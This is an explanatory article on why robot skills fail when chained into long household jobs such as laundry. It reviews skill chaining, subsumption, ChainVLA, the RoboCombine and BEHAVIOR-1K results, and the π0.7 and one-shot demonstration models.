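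They pictured each controller, a feedback rule for one kind of movement, as a funnel. The wide mouth is the set of states the controller can handle, and the narrow end is the state to which it drives the ball. One controller "prepares" another if its narrow end lies inside the other's mouth, which is a form of the joining condition. The team started with the controller that ends at the goal, found others that prepare it, then added controllers that prepare those, until the funnels covered much of the space where the ball might be.

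The robot could not go straight from juggling a ball to palming it, or resting it on the paddle, because a juggled ball bounces too much for the palming controller. The researchers put a catching controller in between to take energy out of the bounce, but catching caused more of the robot's failures than anything else. A sleeve-turning skill would link unloading to folding in the same way.

Instead of following a stored sequence, the program checked the controllers in order, starting with the one closest to the goal, and ran the first whose funnel contained the ball. If something knocked the ball back, an earlier controller took over, and if a lucky bounce carried it forward, the robot skipped some steps. A laundry robot built this way would refold a shirt that fell open on the way to the drawer, without a special rule for that accident. But Burridge and colleagues chose every controller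 by hand, and the robot could not recover a ball that left all the funnels. Similarly, the laundry robot could not handle an inside-out sleeve unless one of its skills could start from there.

A program can also build the chain itself. In 2009 Konidaris and Barto, in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, introduced a method that needs only the final goal and a reward for reaching it:

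1. The program learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby.
2. It records where that skill succeeds and fails, and uses the results to estimate the skill's initiation set.
3. It makes this set the goal of a new skill, and repeats the process until the chain reaches back to the starting point.

In a test of skill chaining on simulated pinball, programs had to steer a ball around obstacles and into a hole. Within 50 attempts, programs that built chains were doing much better than programs that learned the task as one piece, and after 250, the chain-building programs consistently found good solutions. Programs given the finished skills at the start did well almost immediately, so the improvement came from the skills themselves. Bagaria and Konidaris's *Option Discovery using Deep Skill Chaining* later combined the method with neural networks to handle more complex states.

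Of these methods, only skill chaining could, in principle, produce the missing sleeve skill without a person's help. After enough bad folds, the program would stop classifying inside-out shirts as ready to fold. It would then have to discover, by trial and error, a movement that turns the sleeve. Hundreds of attempts are quick and harmless in simulated pinball, but at home they would take days and probably ruin some shirts.

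### Doing without a list

Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture in 1986. It runs simple behaviours in layers, all at the same time rather than in sequence, and each behaviour receives data directly from the sensors. The lowest layer might avoid obstacles, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might make it explore. A higher layer can block or replace the signals of a lower one, and no central program decides what the robot does next.

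A robot that collects dirty clothes could have one layer that avoids furniture, one that wanders, one that grasps any cloth within reach and one that opens the gripper over the basket. It would search for clothes, pick them up, carry them and drop them in the basket without having that sequence stored. If a child took a sock out of its gripper, it would go back to wandering until it found more cloth. The designer sets the priorities among the layers, but the order of events depends on what the robot encounters.

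The design handles interruptions well, but it works badly when the job depends on something the sensors cannot detect at that moment. If a clean shirt on the bed looks just like a dirty one, the robot will carry it back to the basket. If a job needs a behaviour that no layer provides, the robot carries on with the behaviours it has.

*ChainVLA* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that also works without a list or a separate planner, but adds memory. The system is a single vision-language-action model, so the links in its chain are successive predictions instead of separate skills. Such a model usually predicts a short stretch of movement, has the robot carry out the first part, then predicts again from new images. It normally discards the rest of the previous prediction, along with any record of what the robot has already done.

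ChainVLA carries forward a record of the task's progress and the unfinished part of its last predicted movement. The record combines a running summary with a few stored moments from earlier in the task. The model can revise the unfinished movement using new images.

The researchers tested ChainVLA on RMBench, a set of five tasks in which the current camera view may not be enough to choose the next action. In one, the robot has to return a block to its original pad when the view no longer shows which pad that was. ChainVLA succeeded in 96% of attempts at this task but only 11% at its worst task. It averaged 62.8% over all five, compared with 52.8% for the next-best system tested on every task. On LIBERO, an easier benchmark where several recent models score above 95%, it averaged 98.8%.

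The RMBench average fell to 3.0% without the progress record, and to 11.2% with the memory in place but without the unfinished movement. Huang and colleagues suggest that small jerks between predictions push the arm off its usual path, so the camera records unfamiliar views and the memory becomes less reliable. Smoothing the movements after each prediction did not help. In the block task, the smoothed movements were at least as smooth as ChainVLA's by several measures, but the robot never succeeded.

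ChainVLA learns the order of its steps from demonstrations. For RMBench, the team trained a separate model for each task on 50 examples, so the results show that a robot can keep its place in a familiar job, but not that it can join skills from different jobs. This kind of memory could help a laundry robot keep track of which of two identical piles it has already washed. To handle the inside-out sleeve, people would probably have to record new demonstrations that include turning it right side out and retrain the model.

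## Why do good skills fail when run in sequence?

A robot can have every skill the laundry needs, and the right order to run them in, and still seldom finish the job. Part of the reason is multiplication. If each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If every step works 95% of the time, a chain of four steps (sorting, washing, folding and storing) finishes about 81% of the time, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. But a real basket of laundry takes many more than four steps, partly because the robot folds garments one at a time. Over 20 steps, the chance of finishing drops to about 36%. To finish all 20 steps 90% of the time, the robot would need each step to work about 99.5% of the time.

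In theory, retrying failed steps makes a long job much more likely to succeed. If the robot notices every failure and tries once more, a step with a 5% failure rate fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the time. A 20-step job then finishes 95% of the time. This is why LiLo-VLA, the system from the previous section that repeats failed steps, did so badly without its recovery rules.

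Real robots miss some of their failures. If a robot notices a share d of them, one retry raises the success rate of a step from p to

p + (1 − p) × d × p

where the second term covers attempts that fail, get noticed and then succeed. With p at 95%, the chance of finishing the whole job is:

| Steps | No retries | One retry, robot notices every failure | One retry, robot notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
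| 4 | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 77% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 59% |

Over 20 steps, a robot that misses half its failures loses more than half the benefit of retrying.

### What a retry cannot fix

Some mistakes only become visible later. If a robot leaves a tissue in a pocket, the washing machine still looks correctly loaded on camera, but an hour later every dark shirt has white fluff on it.

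Other failures cannot be undone. If the robot washes a wool jumper on a hot cycle, it may notice the mistake when it opens the door, but the jumper has already shrunk. In the formula, an irreversible failure counts the same as an unnoticed one because neither leads to a useful second attempt. If the robot can notice and reverse four failures in five, the 20-step figure is 79%.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is independent of the first, but a robot that overlooks a black sock in a dark drum will probably overlook it again. A 5% failure rate could mean that the robot fails on any garment one time in 20, in which case retrying works, or that it fails every time on one garment in 20, in which case retrying doesn't help.

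Real failure rates look like a mixture of the two. The evidence comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated household activities that Stanford researchers use to test robots. Their 2026 challenge used 100 of them. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second. It finished 40.9% of its attempts in the team's own tests, but results varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in all 30 attempts at picking up trash and in none of 30 at cleaning a trumpet, where retrying would not have helped.

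For many other tasks, another attempt would have helped. When the team took the best result for each starting scene from all its past runs, under various settings, the success rate was 79.5%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another system, which finished 45.4% of its attempts but succeeded at least once on 88 of the 100 tasks. These figures are optimistic for retries at home, because every attempt began in a fresh copy of the scene, while a household robot has to start its second attempt from whatever state the first one left.

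In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) describe the ninth-placed entry and report that a single failed grasp ended many of its attempts. The human demonstrations contained almost no recoveries for the robot to imitate. The team tried adding a language model that monitored the camera feeds and called for help when the robot stopped making progress, such as when it repeatedly failed the same grasp. They found no gain they could attribute to the interventions.

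Dependence between failures can also make a chain succeed more often. Suppose one home in 20 has lighting that ruins every step, and nothing ever goes wrong in the other 19. Each step then works 95% of the time on average, and so does the whole 20-step job. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the expected result only if the steps fail independently, so the actual rate can be higher or lower. A rate far below the product suggests that earlier steps are spoiling later ones.

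### A success that spoils the next step

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported such a result in *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their simulated robot had to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut and turn the nut by at least 60 degrees. They started with three skills based on π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and used trial and error to train a small correction for each. They tested each skill separately, starting from good states that an expert program had produced, and then ran the skills in sequence.

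| Version of the skills | Grasp | Fit | Turn | Product of the three | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | 87.1% | 45.7% | 93.4% | 37% | 41.4% |
| Rewarded for their own success | 98.4% | 92.2% | 99.2% | 90% | 54.5% |
| Rewarded for setting up the next skill | 95.7% | 91.4% | 99.8% | 87% | 85.6% |

Before the corrections, multiplying the three skills' success rates roughly predicted how often the whole job would succeed. Training each skill for its own success then doubled the success rate for fitting the wrench, and all three skills looked excellent individually. But the whole job succeeded much less often than those rates predicted. The training had rewarded any grasp that held the wrench, so the robot learned to grasp it more reliably but at angles that made it harder to fit onto the nut.

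To correct this, Liu and colleagues collected 2,560 successful end states at each handoff and ran the next skill five times from each one. They used the results to train a network to estimate the next skill's chance of success from an image of the end state. During training, they multiplied the reward for finishing a skill by this estimate, so a secure but awkward grasp received a smaller reward than one that suited the next skill. They trained the last skill first and worked backwards, much as Burridge and colleagues had designed their ping-pong controllers.

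The grasping skill became slightly less reliable when tested alone, but the success rate for the whole job rose from 54.5% to 85.6%, almost exactly the product of the individual skills' success rates. A laundry robot could have the same problem if its builders counted any folded stack as a success. The folding skill might learn to make leaning stacks quickly, and the storing skill would drop them on the way to the drawer.

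This result comes from one task in one simulator, with parts that fit together to within two millimetres. Few handoffs in a laundry need that much precision. But it shows that better scores on separate skills can barely improve performance on the whole job.

### RoboCombine and the start-state gap

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, tested many more handoffs. Their benchmark, RoboCombine, uses 50 simulated tabletop skills, such as placing a cup on a coaster. Each of its 19 test jobs joins two familiar skills in a combination that did not appear in training, such as placing the cup on the coaster and then the bread in a basket. Each system attempted every job 20 times, for a total of 380 attempts, and had to finish both steps in the right order.

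One natural remedy is to train the robot on whole sequences. In a separate experiment, the team took a model that had learned the single skills and trained it further on a mixture of single skills and complete sequences. It finished 40.0% of its attempts at combinations it had seen in training and 7.7% of its attempts at new ones. Among the new combinations, it finished 15.0% of attempts at those that partly overlapped with the training sequences and 4.4% at those that did not. The model had apparently learned particular sequences rather than a general way of joining skills.

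The alternative is to train only single skills and switch between them. Such a robot can fail because it picks the wrong order, switches too early or too late, or has to start the next skill from a situation where that skill doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by supplying the correct order and the correct moment to switch. Even then, Motus, the best of four models, finished only 19.7% of its attempts. When a small network decided when to switch, with the order still correct, Motus finished 17.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. So neither order nor timing was the main obstacle for Motus.

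Motus did far worse on sequences of skills than its success rates on the individual skills would predict. Tested alone, it places a fan on its pad 91% of the time and turns a switch 84% of the time. Multiplying these rates predicts 76% success for the two together, but Motus failed all 20 attempts at doing one after the other. Across the 18 jobs whose skills clearly match the published single-skill results, the predicted success rate averages about 77%. Better single skills did not guarantee better results on sequences either. FastWAM, another model, averaged 92% on the single skills, compared with 89% for Motus, but finished only 6.1% of the two-step jobs.

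Zhang and colleagues blame the start-state gap. During training, each skill started from a standard state, but in a chain, the second skill starts with the arm wherever the first one left it and some objects already moved. A policy that learned by imitation may have no example of what to do from there, so the chain fails the joining condition.

A skill could succeed after one skill and fail after another. This makes skills harder to recombine, because ten skills form 90 ordered pairs of different skills, and each pair is a handoff that might need checking.

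To address this, the team trained each skill from a wider range of starting states. They took states from late in successful single-skill recordings, when the arm and objects are roughly where a handoff would leave them, and kept those from which the skill being trained was still possible. The simulator then ran that skill from these states to produce new training examples. The team trained the policy on equal parts ordinary and new examples, none of which contained a whole sequence.

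They applied the repair to a version of π0.5 and compared it with two simpler fixes, again supplying the order and timing themselves. The first column of results below is the whole-job rate divided by the second-step rate.

| Version | First step done | Second step done, if the first was | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 7.5% | 2.63% |
| Trained from randomly altered states | 34% | 12.5% | 4.21% |
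| Arm returned to its standard pose between steps | 32% | 29.8% | 9.47% |
| Trained from likely handoff states | 46% | 39.9% | 18.16% |

Returning the arm to its usual pose helped a good deal, so the arm's position accounts for part of the gap. Resetting the arm could not restore the objects that the first skill had moved. Training on random states helped little, probably because many of them look nothing like the states that a real skill leaves behind.

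The start-state gap cannot explain the failures in the first column. The original policy completed the first step only 35% of the time, so most attempts failed before any handoff. In published tests, π0.5 averaged 83% on the single skills. One possible cause of the lower rate is that a two-step scene has to contain the objects for both steps, so it looks unfamiliar from the start.

Still, most of the improvement came from the handoff. If the repair had raised only the second step's success rate, the success rate for the whole job would have risen from 2.63% to about 14%. Engineers can narrow the start-state gap, but the repaired robot still fails four times in five, which is far too often for household work.

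The team also ran a version of the experiment on a real two-armed robot, with 16 skills and 13 jobs of two to five steps. When the skills were tested alone, their success ranged from ten out of ten attempts for opening a drawer to two out of ten for moving a cube from the drawer to the right-hand plate. The robot had five attempts at each job, and the researchers scored how far it got rather than whether it finished. In a two-step job it earned 0.5 for finishing the first step, 0.7 for moving on to the second and 1.0 for finishing both.

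Separately trained skills, switched in the correct order, made average progress of 0.67, compared with 0.35 for a model trained on whole sequences. The two approaches were about equal on sequences that model had practised (0.52 for separate skills and 0.57 for whole-sequence training). On new sequences, separate skills scored 0.77 and whole-sequence training scored 0.05. These numbers are rough, with only five attempts per job, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to luck. The result supports keeping skills separate if the owner wants the robot to do new jobs, although a person still chose the order of the skills.

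Some handoffs between skills caused little trouble on the real robot. When separate skills had to put a persimmon on a plate and then press a stop button, average progress was 0.94, so under the scoring rules the robot must have finished four of five attempts. The repair also made less difference on the real robot than in simulation, raising average progress from 0.75 to 0.80 when the switching times were supplied.

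### Behavior-Skill tests skills without handoffs

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Behavior-Skill* by removing the handoff between skills. They divided recordings of people steering a simulated robot through 50 BEHAVIOR-1K tasks into 235,492 short pieces, each showing one skill. To test a skill, they rebuilt the simulated house as it was when the person began that piece, so no earlier mistakes by the robot could affect the result. The robot then received an instruction for that skill and up to twice the time the person had taken.

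Even under these conditions, the robots failed more often than not. π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills in an average demonstration, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5%. Both models had trained on instructions for the individual skills. With only an instruction for the whole task, they completed 42.4% and 36.9%. They struggled with many of the same skills, including closing doors, opening lids, picking objects up and pouring.

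A skill's name was a poor guide to whether it would work. In a closer study of 12 tasks, a version of π0.5 succeeded at "open door" 9% of the time when making microwave popcorn and 78% when cooking hot dogs. Success on "place in" ranged from 15% for putting shoes on a rack to 88% for hot dogs.

Ma and colleagues also compared whole-task scores with single-skill scores for three tasks:

| Task | Whole-task score | Skills completed when tested alone |
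|---|---|---|
| Wash a baseball cap | 0% | 80% |
| Cook hot dogs | 0% | 69% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 10% | 75% |

Making popcorn takes eight skills. A robot that succeeds at each skill 75% of the time would complete all eight about 10% of the time, which matches the robot's score of 0.10. The exact match is partly luck, since the eight skills are not equally hard. But a robot that fails a quarter of its steps would rarely make popcorn even without problems at the handoffs between skills, so the low score doesn't prove that the handoffs cause the failures.

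### Weak handoffs or weak skills?

RoboCombine points to the handoffs between skills and Behavior-Skill to the skills themselves, but each experiment's design favoured its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues picked tabletop skills that already worked well alone. Ma and colleagues never ran skills in sequence, and they acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover how skills depend on each other. The benchmark's starting states come from human demonstrations, so a robot in a real chain will usually start from a worse state.

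A fairer comparison comes from *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, in which Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested the same π0.5-based skills in the same house, both individually and in sequence. From clean starting states, the robot picked up an object in 28 of 29 attempts, placed one object inside another in 11 of 13, and moved to a target in 27 of 35. The researchers then ran the skills in sequence on ten household tasks, three times each. A language model chose the next skill, and a second model examined the camera images to decide whether to continue, retry or change the plan.

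The robot almost never finished a task. On average, it completed 19.5% of the steps in a reference plan. The separate and chained tests used the same houses and objects, so unfamiliar scenery cannot explain the difference between their results, although it might in RoboCombine.

However, the handoffs account for only part of the near-zero success, because ordinary skill failures alone would have kept the robots from finishing most of these jobs. Take a 12-step job in which the robot moves to an object, picks it up, moves to a container and places the object inside, three times over. Multiplying the separate success rates gives an 11% chance of finishing, but the same rates predict that the robot would get through 37% of the steps, on average, before its first failure. Picking up trash, which had a 12-step reference plan, averaged 22%, and two other 12-step tasks averaged 8% and 0%. These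 robots could also retry, which should have put them above 37%. The handoffs therefore made the results considerably worse than skill failures alone would have.

The checks showed that in most failed handoffs, the robot kept trying to get into a good position until its time ran out, rather than moving on from a bad one. When the researchers required the robot to come within arm's reach of an object before trying to grasp it, the system caught 12 more bad handoffs and finished the radio task, but movement failures were still the most common. The samples were small, and people judged progress from video, so the exact percentages could easily shift in a larger test.

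Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) narrowed the cause further in *ManiUnit*. They also restored simulated houses to the start of a skill, then changed only the robot's joint positions and checked that the skill was still possible. This cut the success rates of two models from 60.1% to 26.5% and from 63.5% to 28.2%. Shifting the robot's base instead left both at about 51%. The researchers chose these changes themselves, so the test shows how fragile the skills are, but not how often a previous skill would leave the arm in such a position.

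A result like this makes the two diagnoses harder to tell apart. A skill that works only with the elbow in its usual place is weak, but nobody notices until another skill leaves the elbow somewhere else. The distinction still matters when deciding what to fix. If a robot fails to fold shirts even when a person lays them out, its builders should improve the folding. If it folds those shirts well and fails only after its own unloading skill, they should repair the handoff, using either Zhang and colleagues' method or Liu and colleagues'.

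Improving both the skills and their coordination can greatly increase whole-task success. Wei and colleagues trained a policy on separate skills and added a planner to decide when to use it. On two household tasks, the policy completed 78.7% of individual manipulations, compared with 49.3% for one trained on whole demonstrations. Whole-task success rose from 4.0% to 18.0%. Because the experiment changed the skills and the coordination together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

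### Newer BEHAVIOR-1K scores

Ma and colleagues give 31.4% as the best reported performance on BEHAVIOR-1K. That figure is a Q-score, which counts a finished task as 1 and an unfinished task as the fraction of its goal conditions that the robot met. The share of tasks finished is lower. The winner of the 2025 challenge, for example, finished 12.4% of its attempts, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

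Results from November 2026 are much better:

| System | Tasks | Q-score | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| Galaxea G0.5, the source of the 31.4% | 50 | 0.314 | Not reported |
| He and colleagues, second in 2026 | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| The North Star, 2026 winner | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |

The 2026 tests covered twice as many tasks and allowed less time for each. On the original 50 tasks, He and colleagues' system had a Q-score of 0.588 in the team's own tests and completed the task in 38.1% of its attempts. It also did well on the three tasks that Ma and colleagues had used as examples of failure. In 30 attempts at each, it made the popcorn 29 times, cooked the hot dogs 26 times and washed the baseball cap 22 times. Robots in simulation can complete long chains of household steps, although the best system still fails more than half the time.

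Larchenko and colleagues looked at why their robots failed on ten tasks in both years. When an attempt failed for several reasons, they counted a fraction of it under each. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13.0 to 6.7, while dexterity failures, mostly inaccurate picking and placing, stayed at about 30. The team points out that a robot that makes fewer early mistakes reaches more of the difficult steps, so its dexterity may have improved even though the number of dexterity failures didn't fall. The labels also don't distinguish a skill that was always weak from one that began in a bad state.

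A start-state gap can arise without any previous skill. On the bacon-cooking task, the 2025 robot had a Q-score of 0.757, and the 2026 robot scored zero. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray of bacon was on a lower fridge shelf, about 41 centimetres below its position in every training demonstration. The 2026 robot also scored zero in the other three scenes, so the shelf cannot be the whole explanation. But a family could easily cause the same problem by putting the detergent back on a different shelf.

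These scores are evidence for the completion claim, not for recombination. Stanford provided 20,000 human demonstrations, 200 for each of the 100 tasks. The robots faced new arrangements of objects, but their training had included complete demonstrations of every task.

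## Does one model trained on many tasks recombine what it knows?

Stanford could record demonstrations for all 100 of its tasks, but no household could do the same for every chore it will need. An alternative is to train a single network on many tasks, so that recordings of one job also improve its performance on others. If a robot folds towels and shirts with two separate policies, each has to learn from its own recordings that cloth sags when the gripper holds only one corner. A single network can learn this once, because every recording adjusts the same weights, the numbers that determine what the network does.

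If enough of this knowledge carries over, the network might be able to do tasks that none of its recordings show. Physical Intelligence tested this in April 2026 with π0.7, a successor to π0.5, the model that did badly when other researchers rearranged the steps of its tasks.

### What goes into π0.7

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe a vision-language-action model with about 5 billion weights. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text, and another 860 million turn its output into movement. Each prediction covers the next 50 control steps, or one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before the model predicts again.

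The company's earlier models received only a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 can contain much more:

| Part of the prompt | What it describes | Example for a good fold |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole job | "Fold the shirt" |
| Subtask | The next step | "Fold in the left sleeve" |
| Speed | Length of the recording in control steps | 2,000 (40 seconds on most robots) |
| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
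| Mistake | Whether the robot makes an error in this stretch | False |
| Control mode | Whether to control the joints or the position of the hand | Joints |
| Goal pictures | What the cameras should soon see | The shirt with its left sleeve folded in |

During training, the team randomly left out most of these parts, so the model can work with whichever ones a user supplies.

Two other networks can fill in the prompt. A high-level policy takes the scene as input and outputs the next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". A world model then generates the goal pictures, which show what the scene should look like once the subtask is complete. These can specify details that the words leave out, such as where to grip the handle. The world model generates new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it stays the same.

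π0.7 still has a coordinator and works through a job in steps, but unlike a chain of machines, it uses the same network to carry out every step.

### Learning from bad examples

A robot that learns by imitation normally needs good examples, because it copies whatever its recordings show. Suppose 30 out of 100 recordings of shirt folding are neat and 70 are sloppy. A network that learned these recordings perfectly, without labels, would choose its first movement according to

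P(movement) = 0.3 × P(movement | neat) + 0.7 × P(movement | sloppy)

and would usually fold sloppily. Developers often deal with this by discarding the sloppy recordings. But those recordings also contain useful information, such as what a sleeve looks like from above and how cotton moves when a gripper pulls it.

Quality labels let the network learn neat and sloppy folding separately while still learning about cloth from both. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the recordings for that task.

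Bad recordings may also help with the start-state gap. Failed attempts contain many awkward situations that clean demonstrations rarely show, such as a half-folded shirt sliding off the table. Ai and colleagues credit this variety with making the model more robust.

To test the labels, the team sorted its laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them. Adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell.

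Many of the additional recordings came from robots working on their own, including robots run by specialist models that Physical Intelligence had trained by trial and error to make espresso, build boxes or fold laundry. π0.7 roughly matched the specialists' success rates without extra training for any one task, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did. When the team removed the recordings of robots working on their own, π0.7 performed worse on all the tasks the team compared.

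π0.7 can also handle the inside-out shirt that caused trouble for the chains described earlier. In one test, the robot had to pick up an inside-out T-shirt, turn the body and both sleeves the right way out, fold it and add it to a pile. π0.7 did about as well as an earlier model trained specially for this job. But π0.7 had practised it too, so the result shows how much one network can hold rather than whether it can combine skills in new ways.

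### Folding with unfamiliar arms

Most of the company's folding recordings came from a robot with two small, light arms. The researchers tried the same job on a pair of UR5e arms, industrial machines that are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. They had recorded other tasks on these arms but no laundry folding.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried to fold a shirt by controlling the UR5e arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience and had used the smaller robot extensively, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without practising first, starting with the shirt flat on the table.

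The operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. With partial credit for unfinished folds, the operators scored 90.9% and π0.7 scored 85.6%. Thirty attempts cannot produce exactly 80.6%, so the number of attempts or the averaging method must differ slightly from the description.

This is an impressive result for a robot with no folding data of its own. But the operators, who could all have easily folded the shirt by hand, were using awkward equipment for the first time and would probably have improved with practice.

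The robot also used a different grasp instead of replaying the smaller robot's movements. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while π0.7 made the UR5e grasp it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. The model had apparently combined what it had learned about folding with what it had learned about moving these arms. A household that replaced its robot might therefore not have to teach the new one to fold. However, the model had already learned the task and the order of its steps.

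### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

The team had not deliberately collected any recordings of a robot loading an air fryer. The robot earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up a sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the fryer.

In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the robot, when told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer with the left hand". Ai and colleagues show these scores in a bar chart without exact figures. Their earlier models did very poorly even with coaching, because they generally could not follow the instructions well enough.

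In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. After the team spent about half an hour improving the wording of the instructions, the success rate rose to 95%. Shi blamed the initial failures on the team's prompting rather than on the robot.

If the wording was all that changed, the network could already make the necessary movements. But the researchers improved their instructions on the same task they were testing, so 95% is probably too high for the next unfamiliar appliance. The human coach also acted as the coordinator by working out that the fryer had to be open before the potato could go in.

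The researchers then used their coaching sessions to train the high-level policy, which learned to name the steps itself. On five tasks, including loading the air fryer and toasting a bagel, the robot did about as well with this policy as with a live coach. Nobody had to record new movements. An owner could perhaps teach a laundry robot to pack a suitcase the same way, by talking it through the job several times. But its success wouldn't show that it could work out the steps of a job nobody had explained, because the coaching would have taught it the order.

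π0.7 can do some shorter new tasks without coaching, such as pressing down the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues put its success rate on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, at 60% to 80%, compared with more than 90% on many familiar ones. If every step of a five-step job worked 70% of the time, the robot would finish about 17% of its attempts without retries.

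### Showing the robot what to do

Some movements are easier to show than to describe. In August 2026, two companies reported that their robots could copy a new task from a single demonstration without changing the network's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because the demonstration is part of the network's input rather than its training data.

In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a person demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers that record video and movement. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task. Across ten simple tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small training updates using five minutes of demonstrations per task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

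Generalist also put two separate demonstrations into the memory, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did both in a single run and added movements that neither recording contained, such as changing its grip between the two tasks. This matters for the handoff problem because the network itself produced the movement from the end state of one task to the start state of the next. But the company presents this as an example and gives no success rate for joined tasks.

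Skild AI's S1 attempts much longer jobs, some of which take ten minutes and involve dozens of steps. *Introducing S1* describes the robot potting a plant, making pancakes, brewing coffee and assembling a kit, each from one demonstration video. The company says none of these jobs were in the training data. In the potting example, S1 began work 11 minutes after the team started recording the demonstration video.

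Skild trained one version of S1 to follow a video and another to follow written instructions, using the same 100,000 hours of data and nearly the same network. On unfamiliar tasks, the video version completed 66% of the steps and the text version 9%. This gap is good evidence that an instruction can leave out information the robot needs.

The 66% is a success rate for single steps, and the rate for whole jobs could be much lower. Whenever a step failed, a person intervened so that the team could score the remaining steps. Mossalgue points out in *Skild's S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video* that this leaves the rate of unaided completion unknown. If each step independently succeeded 66% of the time and the robot never retried, it would finish a ten-step job less than 2% of the time. S1 does sometimes retry, so its real rate may be higher.

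More training on the new task still helps. Skild estimates that the written version would need about 380 demonstrations of a task to match what the video version does with one. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%.

Another developer, Figure, also found that broad training data improves performance in unfamiliar situations. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The chores were of familiar kinds, so the test covers new settings but not new orders of steps.

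University researchers and NVIDIA found a smaller improvement with a more open method in *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). They added 45,900 hours of first-person video filmed by people to 14,600 hours of robot data. The average success rate on 20 real-world tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no extra training for any task. The companies' scores are much higher, but the tasks and scoring methods differ too much for a fair comparison.

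### Recombination or resemblance?

A model can appear to solve a new problem when its training data contains something very similar. Researchers who test language models have struggled with this for years, since exam questions often turn up in the models' training text. Robot data has the same problem, and near-duplicates are harder to find because two videos of the same job can look very different.

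Physical Intelligence searched its training data for air fryers. It found two recordings of a robot closing one in a home, along with some material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company says these examples are quite different from its test and regards the result as an early sign of recombination.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disputes how different the air fryer test is from the training data. In the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. The test is mostly the same task with a sweet potato instead of a bottle. On this reading, the air fryer result resembles the shirt result, with the robot carrying over a known sequence to a different body and object. That is useful generalization, but weaker evidence that the robot can put steps in a new order.

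Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure which tasks are truly new, because related behaviour may appear in the data under another label or as an unplanned part of another task. They argue that recombination means reusing pieces of old behaviour, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is truly new.

They are right if the owner only wants the sweet potato cooked. The difference matters when the owner wants to know what else the robot can do. If the robot needs a close match in its training data, the owner can't tell which new jobs it will manage.

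Several kinds of test could help to tell the two apart:

- **Searching the data.** Generalist looked for precedents after its robot, trained briefly to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it in. A text search of 1,891,392 scenes found nothing very similar. But a text search can miss a dustpan that nobody mentioned in the description.
- **Removing the closest matches.** Researchers could delete the air fryer recordings, retrain the model and repeat the test. A second model, trained without the same number of random recordings, would show whether those particular examples mattered.
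- **Asking for the opposite of what the data shows.** Physical Intelligence had recordings of robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but had collected none of the reverse. It then asked π0.7 to move food from the microwave to the fridge.
- **Increasing the distance gradually.** Skild moved objects farther from their positions in training, then replaced them, and finally placed them so that the robot had to do half the actions with its other arm. In this last condition, the version that followed written instructions lost up to three times as much performance as the one that followed video.

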